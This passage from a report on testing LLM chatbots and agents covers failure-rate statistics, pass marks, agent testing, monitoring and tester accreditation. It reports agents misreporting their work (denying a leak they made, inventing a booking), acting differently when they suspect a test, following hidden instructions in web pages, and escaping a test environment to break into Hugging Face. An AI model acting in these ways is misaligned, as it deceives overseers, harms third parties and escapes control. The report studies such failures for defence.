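The correction strengthens Mohiuddin's main argument that testers can't find rare failures simply by asking more questions. Simulation can help by concentrating on situations where failures are more likely. Suppose an airport chatbot fails in 0.01% of all conversations, but in 5% of those where a traveller changes flights halfway through. Fifty-nine simulated conversations of that kind would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. However, the tester has to think of testing flight changes, and the result doesn't show how often the chatbot fails overall.

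Mohiuddin also suggests reporting simulation results as a density of failures, such as one critical failure in 5,000 runs. A single failure is weak evidence of the true rate, which in this example could be anywhere from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900.

### Tests that are not independent

All these calculations treat the tests as independent, meaning that a failure on one question doesn't make a failure on another more likely. Many test sets in the pilot were not independent. The 680 attacks on Fourtitude's chatbot, for example, were ten versions each of 68 seed prompts. If the chatbot didn't know about a particular custom, it would probably fail several of the ten versions of a prompt about it.

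Statisticians estimate how many independent tests such a set is worth by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of versions of each seed and r is the correlation between the results of versions from the same seed. If those results were unrelated, r would be 0 and the 680 prompts would count as 680 tests. If all ten versions of a seed always passed or failed together, r would be 1 and the prompts would count as 68 tests. With r at 0.5, they would count as about 124.

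Conversations raise the same problem. A chatbot that gives a traveller the wrong terminal in its second reply may repeat the mistake in its third and fourth, so a tester should usually count conversations instead of replies.

Repeating the same question adds less information than asking a new one. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions ten times each and always fails the same five. With 50 failures in 1,000 runs, the failure rate seems to lie between 4% and 6.5%. But the tester has tried only 100 different questions, so the results support only a wider range of 2% to 11% for new questions. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, cites Miller's finding that the standard error, a measure of random error, could be more than three times the usual figure after allowing for repeated sampling of the same question. Tripling the standard error has the same effect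 as running a ninth as many tests.

Testers can correct for related questions by adding a term for how often a system fails them together. Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction also gave poor intervals when the test set was small, so they prefer Bayesian models that include the grouping of questions from the start.

How much repetition helps depends on what the tester wants to know. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Their method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes two sets of questions on which LLMs averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models did well on some questions and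 badly on others, but answered each one fairly consistently. They were less consistent on logic questions when a question was repeated. A tester would therefore learn more about performance on table problems by adding new questions than by repeating old ones, and repetition would help more with logic than with tables.

Deployers usually care how a system will perform on the wider population of cases it will face. A hospital wants to know how its summariser will handle the next patient's report, and the score on 100 old reports matters mainly as evidence of that. NIST found that two LLMs could differ significantly on a fixed set of questions but not on the wider population of questions. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that its product beat a competitor's on a benchmark without showing that it would do better for the buyer.

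Some repetition is still necessary because an LLM's answers vary. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), nine countries and the European Union recommend running each test several times and reporting the uncertainty. They warn that answers can vary even when the model's temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero, partly because of how providers process requests in batches. In the pilot, inconsistent answers made it hard to get repeatable results for three applications.

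Testers also need a rule for combining the results of repeated runs. A chatbot that answers a question correctly 90% of the time has a 59% chance of being right in all of five runs and a 99% chance of being right in at least three, so a tester could report it as unreliable or nearly perfect by changing the rule. The average is the most informative measure for ordinary customer questions, because each customer normally asks once, but the worst of several runs matters more for dangerous advice.

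If testers lack the resources to repeat every test, IMDA suggests running the full set once and repeating a smaller group, such as prompts that produced borderline unsafe answers. This is a sensible use of limited time, but testers should leave the repeats out of the overall failure rate because those prompts were more likely than most to fail again.

### Test questions and real use

A large independent sample can still mislead if its mix of questions differs from what users ask. Suppose half of a tester's questions are routine and half are hard, and the chatbot fails 1% of the routine ones and 15% of the hard ones. The test gives a failure rate of 8%. If only 2% of users' questions are hard, users will see a failure rate of about 1.3%.

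Tests can also understate the failure rate if the questions are too easy, as synthetic ones can be. Testers can correct the mix if they know how often each kind of question occurs in real use. Otherwise, a red-teaming failure rate is best read as a measure of how well the system resists those particular attacks.

An overall score may also combine tests that have little in common. CheckMate is a volunteer-run service that checks suspected scams and false claims on WhatsApp. Advai, a British testing firm, attacked it with prompts that included 300 from one public benchmark, 100 from another and 386 that people had written for the service. According to IMDA, the custom prompts were essential for finding weaknesses particular to CheckMate. An average score across all the prompts would have depended largely on how many came from each source.

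IMDA recommends breaking results down by topic, type of harm or group of users. This helps deployers find weak spots, but it leaves fewer tests in each category. If a tester divides 300 questions equally among ten medical fields, each field gets only 30, and a field with no failures in testing could still have a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

Testing conditions can differ from real use in other ways too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may change its behaviour if something in the prompt suggests it is being tested. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to NIST's draft guidance on evaluations, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models. Its preliminary results fit a growing number of field reports that agents do worse in real use than on benchmarks.

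### Setting the pass mark

A threshold is the score at which an organisation treats a test as passed. IMDA advises organisations to set it before they test, so that the result doesn't influence what they accept. Otherwise, a team whose chatbot scores 91% may decide that 90% is enough. The team can still change the threshold later, but it should record its evidence for the change. It might lower the threshold if it has added a safeguard, or raise it if the failures prove more serious than expected.

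The right threshold depends mainly on how much harm a failure could cause and whether somebody catches it first. Suppose a bank's tool drafts 10,000 emails a month and 2% contain an error. If staff catch nine errors in ten, 20 faulty emails will reach clients, compared with 200 if nobody checks. A deployer that relies on staff to catch errors should measure how many they catch, because people who review a lot of output get tired or begin to trust the system too much.

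The same considerations affect how much testing to do. IMDA recommends covering more topics and testing each one more thoroughly when the stakes are higher, but still suggests a few simple tests for minor risks. Resaro's *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* draws a similar lesson, that the scope of testing should be proportional to the risks. Neither gives a number of tests, but the table above can help. A deployer that could tolerate one failure in 1,000 uses would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the system fails no more often than that.

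For illegal content and subjects such as self-harm, IMDA recommends that an application pass only if it has no failures on the benchmark. It acknowledges that an application that passes could still produce such content in unusual cases. For example, a perfect score on 100 prompts would rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

Even that conclusion may be too generous, because IMDA tells developers to fix the failures and test again until none remain. If they use the same prompts each time, they may fix the application for those prompts but not for similar ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls reporting results on the same data used to make adjustments one of the most common and consequential mistakes in evaluating models. As a rough guide, it suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final test. For a set of 300, that would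 be 60 to 90 questions, and a final test without failures would rule out only failure rates above about 3% to 5%.

Where a law or a sector's rules set a minimum, the deployer has to meet it. IMDA gives the example of a rule requiring 95% accuracy in fraud detection, but doesn't name an actual regulation. Because fraud is rare, overall accuracy would be as misleading here as it is for LLM judges.

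Where no absolute standard exists, IMDA suggests comparing the application with human performance, similar products, the underlying model or an earlier version. Comparison with people makes sense when the application takes over their work, but it requires measuring how well they do it. A healthcare provider that worked with Resaro compared an AI tool for sorting chest X-rays with a practising radiologist. One radiologist is a weak standard for a whole profession. The tool could also have had good overall accuracy and still missed too many abnormalities, so the evaluation also examined the balance between false alarms and missed findings.

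Comparisons with earlier versions need large samples too. Suppose an old chatbot passes 92 of 100 tests and a new version passes 95 of the same 100, fixing five failures and introducing two. By the usual formula, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about −2 to +8 percentage points, so the new version could be slightly worse. If a company accepts every version that seems no worse than the last on 100 tests, quality could decline over several releases without anyone noticing.

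Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default threshold of 95% safe responses, which agencies can adjust. The service includes 1,600 prompts, so an application that answered all of them could give 80 unsafe replies and still pass. IMDA justifies the threshold by arguing that most users won't try sophisticated attacks and that no application can resist every attack. This is reasonable for mildly embarrassing replies. For more serious failures, such as advice that could mislead citizens, IMDA expects an agency to investigate even a single case, regardless of the overall score.

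A 95% pass mark can also give the wrong verdict by chance. On 100 independent tests, an application with a true failure rate of 8% would pass about 18% of the time, and one with a rate of 4% would fail about 21% of the time. A stricter rule would pass an application only if the whole uncertainty range for its failure rate is below the rate the deployer can accept. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, an application could fail at most one of the 100 tests.

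### Grades instead of pass or fail

Under a single pass mark of 95%, a system that scores 94.9% fails, while one that scores 95.1% gets the same result as one that scores 99.9%. Resaro's alternative, the AI Solutions Quality Index, grades each aspect of a system from A (state of the art) to E (inadequate performance), with basic adequacy for operation in between. *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, which Resaro and Partnership on AI launched on 19 May 2026 (Resaro, 2026), describes the method. Partnership on AI is a non-profit group of companies, academics and civil society organisations, but Resaro led the paper and uses the index in its commercial work.

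An index for one kind of application typically has about fifteen indicators, such as accuracy, robustness and security. Resaro does not combine them into an overall grade, because a good accuracy result could then hide a bad security result. When Resaro tested a legal research assistant, for example, it found that the answers were faithful to the documents the search returned, but the search often missed the most relevant ones.

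The interior ministry of the German state of Baden-Württemberg used the index for a public chatbot that answers questions about crime statistics. The ministry planned to launch the chatbot a few weeks before a state election, when a wrong or biased answer could have been especially damaging. Resaro graded the chatbot on twelve indicators, and the recommendation to the minister was based mainly on those grades. Ministry staff also examined results for individual prompts to judge whether the failures mattered. Resaro and Partnership on AI report that the chatbot has performed as expected since launch, but they give no figures.

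Grades are useful when several people have to make different decisions from the same test. An internal chatbot might need only a C for resisting attacks, while a public one might need a B. Grades also give vendors a reason to keep improving after they reach the minimum, and they are easier for a minister to understand than a table of F1 scores.

The minister still had to decide whether to launch the chatbot, and a pass mark fixed in advance makes such a decision easier to check afterwards. With grades alone, an organisation under pressure to launch could see a C and then decide that a C was good enough. For the most serious harms, a middling grade could also make failures that should prevent a launch look acceptable. A deployer can combine the two approaches by setting a minimum grade for each indicator before testing and keeping pass-or-fail requirements for launch that cover the worst failures.

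Grades also require more precise measurement than may be apparent. Suppose an A requires 98% correct answers, a B 95% and a C 90%. An application that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly would receive a B, but its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%, or from a D to almost an A. Resaro is preparing the index for standardisation at ETSI, a European standards organisation. Buyers could compare grades more safely if the standard set a minimum number of independent tests for each grade.

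## Testing AI agents and monitoring systems after release

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent takes actions such as opening files, sending emails and making payments, and any of these can go wrong even if the final result is correct. In 2026, an agent booking a gym class for a user in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got a place could have passed that agent despite the harm to the other person. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, cited the case on 14 October 2026 when announcing new guidance on testing agents, as Chee reported in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026).

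An agent can look safe because it is incompetent. An agent that never manages to open a customer database can't leak anything from it. Testers have to follow the agent's steps, both to catch harmful shortcuts and to check that the agent got far enough that it could have done harm.

### Singapore's Starter Kit for agents

The new guidance is the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability, a companion to IMDA's January kit for LLM applications. IMDA consulted more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), the new kit has four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and logs, then keep monitoring and retesting.

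A shop might use an AI agent to look up orders, pay refunds and email customers. The risks depend on what the agent can access. If it can only look up orders, it might leak data, but if it can also pay refunds, it might lose the shop money. A good test gives the agent a chance to break a rule, for example by asking for a refund slightly above the amount it may approve alone. After the run, testers check both the payment and the log of the agent's actions.

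Chee lists what testers examine, and each item can reveal a failure that leaves the refund itself correct:

| What testers examine | Example of a failure that still ends in the correct refund |
|---|---|
| Tools used | The agent pays through an administrator's tool that keeps no record of approval |
| Information accessed | It reads the customer's whole payment history to check one order |
| Decisions along the way | It approves the refund because the customer is angry, and the order happens to qualify |
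| Permissions and boundaries | It pays $800, although refunds above $500 need a supervisor |
| Safeguards | The filter that should keep card numbers out of emails is broken, but no email happens to contain one |

To find these failures, testers need a log of every tool call, including what the agent sent and what came back. They also need written rules to check the log against, because they can't tell that $800 was too much unless the shop has set a limit.

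### An accounting agent, stage by stage

The kit draws on work in the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, where Knovel Engineering tested a bookkeeping system made by Earlybird. The AI Verify Foundation's *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting* describes the system as a chain of agents. The first reads invoices and receipts that arrive by email and writes entries in the ledger. The second labels each entry and bank transaction as a type of income, expense or debt. The third matches bank transactions with ledger entries, then marks each one as matched, needing review, unmatched or not required. People check those marked as needing review or unmatched.

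Knovel compared the system's extraction, classification and matching with data that people had checked. Scoring these stages separately matters because the finished books can balance despite mistakes, as these invented examples show:

| Stage | What a tester can score | Mistake that balanced books could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | Supplier, date, amount and invoice number | The amount is right but the invoice number is wrong |
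| Classification | The category of each transaction | The agent records a laptop as office supplies |
| Matching | Which entries belong together | A $900 receipt settles invoices of $400 and $500, but the agent matches it to two others, of $300 and $600 |
| Memory | Whether an old decision affects new ones | The agent repeats one wrong category every month |
| Sending doubtful cases to a person | Whether uncertain matches reach a reviewer | The agent marks a guess as a firm match, and the guess is right this time |

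Earlybird's system is harder to test than the summariser at Changi General Hospital because it has a memory. When it recognises a pattern, such as a monthly software subscription, it reuses its earlier decision and skips the analysis. This saves time, but one bad decision can affect many later transactions. Knovel therefore tested sequences of documents as well as single ones, and tried to corrupt the memory with manipulated documents and hidden instructions. Knovel found this harder than attacking a chatbot, because invoices and bank records leave less room for free text.

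The case study gives no scores, but it reports that the effects of single hostile documents did not carry over into later work. It says only that the memory tests "highlighted the importance of layered validation controls", human oversight and other safeguards, without saying whether any attack on the memory succeeded.

The test used about 100 documents and took Earlybird 3 days and Knovel 25 days. At eight hours a day, the combined 28 days come to about 224 hours, more than twice the 50 to 100 hours that many projects in the 2025 pilot needed for simpler applications.

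### Logs and stopping rules for a hiring agent

The testing firm Asenion had similar trouble with Savos, a hiring product from impress.ai with a chatbot that interviews candidates. The chatbot chooses follow-up questions without human involvement, and its replies depend on the conversation so far. Testers could reach it only through a login session, so the two companies had to write extra software to start and repeat conversations. *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally* reports that Asenion logged the prompts, replies and evaluation results, and kept them under version control so that others could trace and repeat the tests.

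Asenion stopped testing a category of risk as soon as one attack succeeded, and rated that category high risk. If no attack succeeded, it continued until it could be 95% confident that the failure rate was no more than 1%, which takes about 300 independent tests. The case study's summary instead gives a margin of error of ±2%, which is a different standard. Stopping early saves effort when a single failure is unacceptable, but it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, which could be half the time or once in 300 attempts. The developer also learns about only one weakness, and has to repeat the tests after fixing it.

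### The international joint testing exercise

Government institutes have tested agents on a larger scale. In July 2025, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science released the results of a joint exercise intended mainly to improve testing methods. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, warns that agents can create new risks if testers check only the final answer.

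*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how two models, acting as agents, attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore led this part of the exercise, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests with a hostile instruction hidden in a file or web page. The rest were harmless requests that needed care, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

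The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, the best pass rates reached about 99%. The models and topics differed, so the comparison is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

The pass rates also reflected both safety and ability. An agent failed a harmless task if it refused the task or couldn't use the tools, and about 30% of harmless tasks in English ended in such execution failures. A 46% pass rate therefore doesn't mean the agent acted dangerously in the other 54%.

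Two LLM judges marked the full records of the agents' steps, and people then marked them independently. The judges disagreed with the people in about 23% and 28% of cases on average and were usually too lenient, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people marked it as a failure, but some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished the task.

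The British institute led a second part, on cybersecurity tasks. The two agents ran into faults in the test computers, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may understate their ability. On one benchmark of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 of them in some attempts but not in others, so a single run could have given a misleading result for any of those 45.

### Scoring correctness and safety separately

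The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea dealt with several of these problems in a later study, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). They gave three agents 12 routine office, customer service and personal tasks, with nobody attacking the system. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times with each agent, for 720 runs in total.

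In one task, an agent has to schedule a meeting with an outside company and email everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes also contain a private reminder that the agent's own company is considering suing the other firm. Four yes-or-no criteria cover correctness, including whether the agent chose the right time and attendees and sent colleagues a reminder. Three cover safety, including whether any email to the outside company mentioned or attached the private notes. An agent could leak the notes as an attachment and still truthfully report that it had sent the summary, so the LLM judge checked the recipients, text and attachments in the email command itself.

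If the agent never sent the email, the judge marked the criteria about the email's content "not applicable" and left them out of the safety score. This prevents an agent from earning safety points by doing nothing, but the score can rest on fewer cases. In Korea's runs of its own six tasks, one agent met 227 of the 283 safety criteria that applied, or 80%. Another 67 did not apply, so the agent demonstrated safe behaviour on 65% of all 350 criteria.

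No agent was both fully correct and fully safe in every run. Between 15% and 58% of runs met every criterion, depending on the agent, the institute and the set of tasks. Correctness and safety differed most clearly in a task where a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must keep private. Singapore ran each agent ten times on this task. Two agents met every correctness criterion in all ten runs but were never fully safe. The third was fully safe in all ten runs and met all the criteria in eight.

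The agents' own reports were also unreliable. One agent noted that it must not reveal a customer's internal risk rating, revealed it to the customer and then reported that it had not done so. Another said a flight payment had gone through although the browser still showed the payment page, then added two flights to a real calendar. Anyone who read only its final message would have thought the booking had succeeded.

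Narrow, factual criteria seem to have helped the LLM judge. In a 10% sample of runs, it agreed with human reviewers on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's tests and 95.6% in Korea's. Some of this agreement was easy to reach, since a judge that passed every criterion would have been right on about 88% of the applicable criteria in Singapore's runs. The judge also wrongly credited an agent with protecting secrets in some software reports when the agent had read only the titles and never saw the secrets. A person marked that criterion "not applicable".

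The institutes got different results with the same tasks, criteria and models. On Singapore's tasks, the safest agent met every criterion in 58% of runs in Singapore's environment and 35% of runs in Korea's. An agent's score therefore depends on the setup in which it was tested, and a deployer with different tools is likely to get a different result.

### The Google and Singapore government sandbox

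Google and three Singapore government agencies tried agents on public-sector work for about four months from August 2025. The agents operated websites much as a person would, by looking at screenshots and then clicking and typing. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026), a summary published on 20 May, describes three uses:

- Checking government websites. The agent measured response times and found inactive pages and filler text that the testers had planted.
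- Testing the safety of chatbots before release. The agent could run large numbers of tests in various languages and formats, though not without errors.
- Helping people apply for social assistance. The agent guided them through the forms.

The summary also warns of weak human oversight, privacy breaches and hostile instructions hidden in web pages, but mostly as general risks. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks* draws on the full report and describes actual failures. Testers gave the social assistance agent personal information that the application did not need, and in "a significant number of cases" the agent entered some of it in the form. The agent also occasionally misread text on a page as an instruction and went to other, potentially malicious websites.

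A check of the finished form might miss both failures, since an application with too much personal information can still be complete and accurate. In the chatbot tests, the model's own content filters at first blocked the harmful prompts the agent was supposed to enter. The agent later entered prompts with close to full accuracy, but entering prompts is much easier than judging the chatbot's replies. Neither account gives the number of trials, so the sandbox is better evidence that these failures occur than of how often they do.

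The agencies recommend that people approve high-risk actions in advance and review lower-risk ones afterwards, if the organisation can reverse them and put things right for anyone affected. By that standard, an agent could check web pages unattended, but a person should probably approve a benefits application before the agent submits it. In the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Agentic AI Systems in the Real World*, a speaker from IBM says most of the company's clients in the region are keen on agents that use tools but are limiting the agents' autonomy for now.

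### Keeping tests away from real systems

Testing AI agents can cause damage. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and software. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon reported that their agents had also broken into other organisations' systems, as Chee notes. Anthropic explained that its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

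A test environment therefore needs technical barriers that hold whatever the agent does. The safest default is to block all outside connections and open only those the test requires. Testers should also use fake passwords and accounts that work nowhere else, watch for unexpected connections during the run, and be able to stop the run at once. They should check the barriers before each test, since a configuration change can remove one unnoticed.

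Isolating agents from real systems makes tests less realistic. In the international exercise, all the tools for the fraud and leakage tasks were simulated, and some agents wrote that they were in a simulation. One agent that Baek and colleagues tested couldn't open a booking site, described its surroundings as a "demo/test environment" and invented a reservation. When agents behave this way, a test is a poor guide to real use.

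Baek and colleagues ran local copies of common tools, such as an email system and a code repository, and filled them with plausible data. But they connected some tasks to a real Slack workspace because they found Slack hard to copy. A separate workspace containing only test accounts would limit the harm from a stray message, though it would be less safe than a local copy.

### Monitoring after release

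Even a careful test covers only the system as it was at the time and the requests that testers thought of. The fourth step in the Starter Kit is to continue the work after release, for chatbots as well as agents.

The most direct way to monitor a system after release is to sample its live use. Each week, staff read a random selection of conversations or agent logs and score them by the criteria used in the original test. They can also review a second sample of suspicious cases, such as complaints or unusual tool calls, but should exclude it when calculating the failure rate.

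The random sample has to include cases that the system handled with confidence. Suppose a bookkeeping agent processes 10,000 transactions a month, marks 9,000 as matched and sends the other 1,000 to a person. If people check only those 1,000, they will miss any wrong matches among the 9,000. If they also checked a random 300 of the matched transactions and found no errors, that would rule out an error rate above about 1%, but there could still be about 90 wrong entries a month. The logs also need protection, because they can contain personal data that the agent is supposed to keep private.

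A deployer can also track how often staff override the system. In its governance framework for agents, IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether that oversight still works. The audits are necessary because a falling override rate is ambiguous. If staff reverse 6% of an agent's decisions in March and 1% in June, the agent may have improved, or the staff may have stopped looking closely.

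Organisations can measure how many errors staff catch by planting known errors, then removing any that staff miss. If staff catch 45 of 50 planted errors in March and 20 of 50 in June, their catch rate has fallen from 90% to 40%. Dividing the override rates by these catch rates gives an estimated true error rate for the agent of about 6.7% in March and 2.5% in June. On these estimates, the agent improved, but by less than the fall in the override rate suggested, and the share of decisions with errors that staff miss rose from 0.7% to 1.5%. This assumes that planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones and that staff reverse only wrong decisions.

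Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to sample. An agent may harm people who don't use it, so they need a way to report problems from outside the product. Chee describes a case in Canada in which Meta's Muse agent gave a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. The buyer had little reason to complain. The deployer also needs logs that show what the agent did, and once it has fixed the fault, it can turn the incident into a new test case.

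Any change to the system is a reason to retest. At impress.ai, a new model has to pass a set of risk tests before it goes into use. A new system prompt, document collection or tool can matter just as much as a new model. If a refund agent that could only draft emails gains permission to send them, a mistake that a person used to catch can now reach a customer, even though the model is the same. The retest should run each task several times, in the same environment and with the same criteria as before, so that a difference in the setup isn't mistaken for a change in the agent.

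Some systems' behaviour can change without an update. Earlybird's agent stores confirmed matches and reuses them, so after a month of work it may treat an invoice differently from the version that Knovel tested. A deployer can check for this by running the same set of test documents every month on a copy of the system with its current memory. If the results get worse while the model and instructions stay the same, the stored matches are the first thing to check.

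## Outside testers, their independence and their accreditation

A deployer's own staff can do most of the testing and monitoring described so far, and they usually know the application better than an outsider. An outside tester can still add skill, fresh test data and independence from the people who built the system. How much these help depends on what the client lets the tester see and publish, and on who pays for the work.

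### What an outsider adds

Many companies have little experience of testing AI. Of the British business leaders surveyed for DSIT's 2024 study, 94% were familiar with performance testing but only 35% with red-teaming. An outside firm that red-teams chatbots every week will know methods of attack that a hospital's IT department has never seen.

Fresh test data matters because a system that has been through several rounds of fixes may do well only on its builder's own questions. An outsider can write new ones and keep them secret.

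Independence helps testers judge a system fairly. A team with a launch date to meet has a reason to interpret a doubtful answer favourably, and an outsider has less at stake. Independence also affects whether people believe the result. According to the UK government, the public cares as much about who does the assurance as about how they do it.

### Access and confidentiality

With black-box access, a tester can send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as log samples or company documents. White-box access gives the tester everything, including the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

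The system prompt and the logs are often the most useful things for a tester of an application to see. A tester who can read the system prompt can aim attacks at its exact wording. Logs also let the tester check that the version under test is the one customers use. Otherwise, a client could supply a more cautious version and the tester would probably not notice.

The UK government says clients hold back because of commercial confidentiality, pressure to deliver products and a failure to recognise the risks. Some companies also don't know what a tester needs, so they worry about handing over too much and weakening their own security.

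An outside tester's contract with a developer can limit its work as much as the technology does. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems negotiate terms case by case, and that the public rarely sees those terms. Developers can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

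The scope that outside investigators agree with a company can limit what they find out, as it did in the investigation of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. The researchers could therefore describe what the agents did but not how training led to it, which is what you would most want to know to prevent a repeat.

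Testers also need to keep their questions secret from a model's owner, who could train the next model on them. Sending the questions to a model on the owner's computers normally reveals them. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. One of the evaluators was AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

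The evaluation ran in a secure enclave, a computer whose hardware encrypts its memory so that even the owner can't read it. Google and AVERI first approved the code that would run there. Google loaded the encrypted weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and AVERI loaded its encrypted questions. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers and grade them.

The pilot still required some trust, because some of Google's code remained closed to inspection and Google's own services verified that the enclave was genuine. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence, and nobody published a score. The method can protect the integrity of a test, but outsiders learn nothing about the model unless the parties agree to publish the results.

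### Competence and independence

A competent tester knows how to find faults, and an independent one has no reason to play them down, but a tester can have one quality without the other. A skilled firm may soften its report because it hopes for another contract, and a university group with no ties to the client may miss the faults.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but they consider this insufficient because the auditor may still expect to lose future work or access to the next model if its report is harsh. They also want auditors to avoid financial stakes in their clients, keep auditing separate from consulting, and observe a waiting period when staff move between auditors and clients.

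Brundage and colleagues also recommend that no single client supply too much of an auditor's income. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. If all clients paid the same, a firm would need at least ten to stay within 10%, or seven to stay within 15%. A young testing firm with three or four clients would exceed both limits, even if its staff were honest. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit because it has so few developers.

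AVERI refuses money from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind. Free access is a much weaker tie than a fee, though AVERI still relies on the companies' goodwill for some of its tools.

### Singapore's accreditation programme

Singapore has focused on the competence of testers. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports that she wanted it to set standards and give people confidence in the testers themselves. On 14 October, the AI Verify Foundation accredited the first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

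According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the technical part of the evaluation compares the specific testing services a firm offers with guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit. The foundation also examines the firm's track record, finances, commitment to doing business in Singapore and capacity to deliver the work. Applicants pay no fee, and accreditation lasts 12 months.

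Each firm is recognised only for specific kinds of testing. According to AsiaOne, Ng Cher Pong said that an accredited firm can't necessarily test every type of AI system. A buyer who wants an agent tested should check that the firm's accreditation covers agents and not only chatbots. The foundation warns that an accredited firm's assessment doesn't cover later changes to the system or risks from connecting it to other products.

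The published accreditation criteria don't include independence from clients. In the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact*, Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion says that accreditation lets testers prove "there is independence" as well as competence, but the criteria don't support the claim about independence. They also fall short of the UK government's definition of accreditation, in which an assessor confirms that an organisation can work impartially as well as competently.

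All five firms had been testers in the 2025 pilot. All except PwC also took part in the Sandbox's 2026 group, where together they tested nine of the 13 applications.

This is understandable, because few firms have tested many generative AI applications and the programme asks for a track record. The foundation had also seen these firms at work, and probably learned more from that than it could have from an application form. The first list would have been less useful to buyers if the foundation had passed over its most experienced testers for firms it didn't know.

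The foundation may have too many roles. It organised the pilot, drew on the Sandbox and industry comments to design the programme, and now judges firms it has worked with for over a year. It may also introduce accredited firms to customers. Rejecting a regular partner would be awkward and could make the foundation's earlier case studies look weaker.

None of this shows that any of the five firms is incompetent. The foundation could ease the worry by accrediting firms that had no part in its earlier programmes and publishing what each firm had to demonstrate. Ng has encouraged more experienced testing firms to apply.

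### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

The British government considered accrediting assurance firms but decided it was too early. In its September 2025 roadmap, it judged that firms offer too many different services for one set of requirements, and that there are too few standards to assess them against. It also considered certifying particular methods, such as a procedure for bias audits. Certification could be slow and expensive, and might suggest that experts agree on a method when they don't.

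The government chose to start with people instead of firms. It plans to develop an AI assurance profession, with a code of ethics, an agreed set of skills and eventually a certificate or register for individuals. Auditors would probably come first because auditing is relatively mature.

In June 2026, the plan was still at an early stage. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), a consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT, had begun work. In its first year, the consortium has to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that different jobs require and map what information testers need from clients. The government had also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with applications due to open in spring 2026, but techUK's statement doesn't mention this funding.

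A professional code could deal with conflicts of interest, which Singapore's criteria leave out. But nobody can do much about a tester who ignores a voluntary code, at least until there is a register to remove them from. The consortium's industry group also represents companies that build, buy and deploy AI. These companies know what information they can safely share, but they have an interest in keeping the demands on them light.

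The Singapore Accreditation Council has a separate scheme for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI. Its *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* dates the scheme to February 2025. UKAS, the British accreditation body, is developing its own. These schemes accredit the bodies that certify a company's management of AI, so they don't establish that anyone can test a chatbot well.

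### Graded audits for frontier developers

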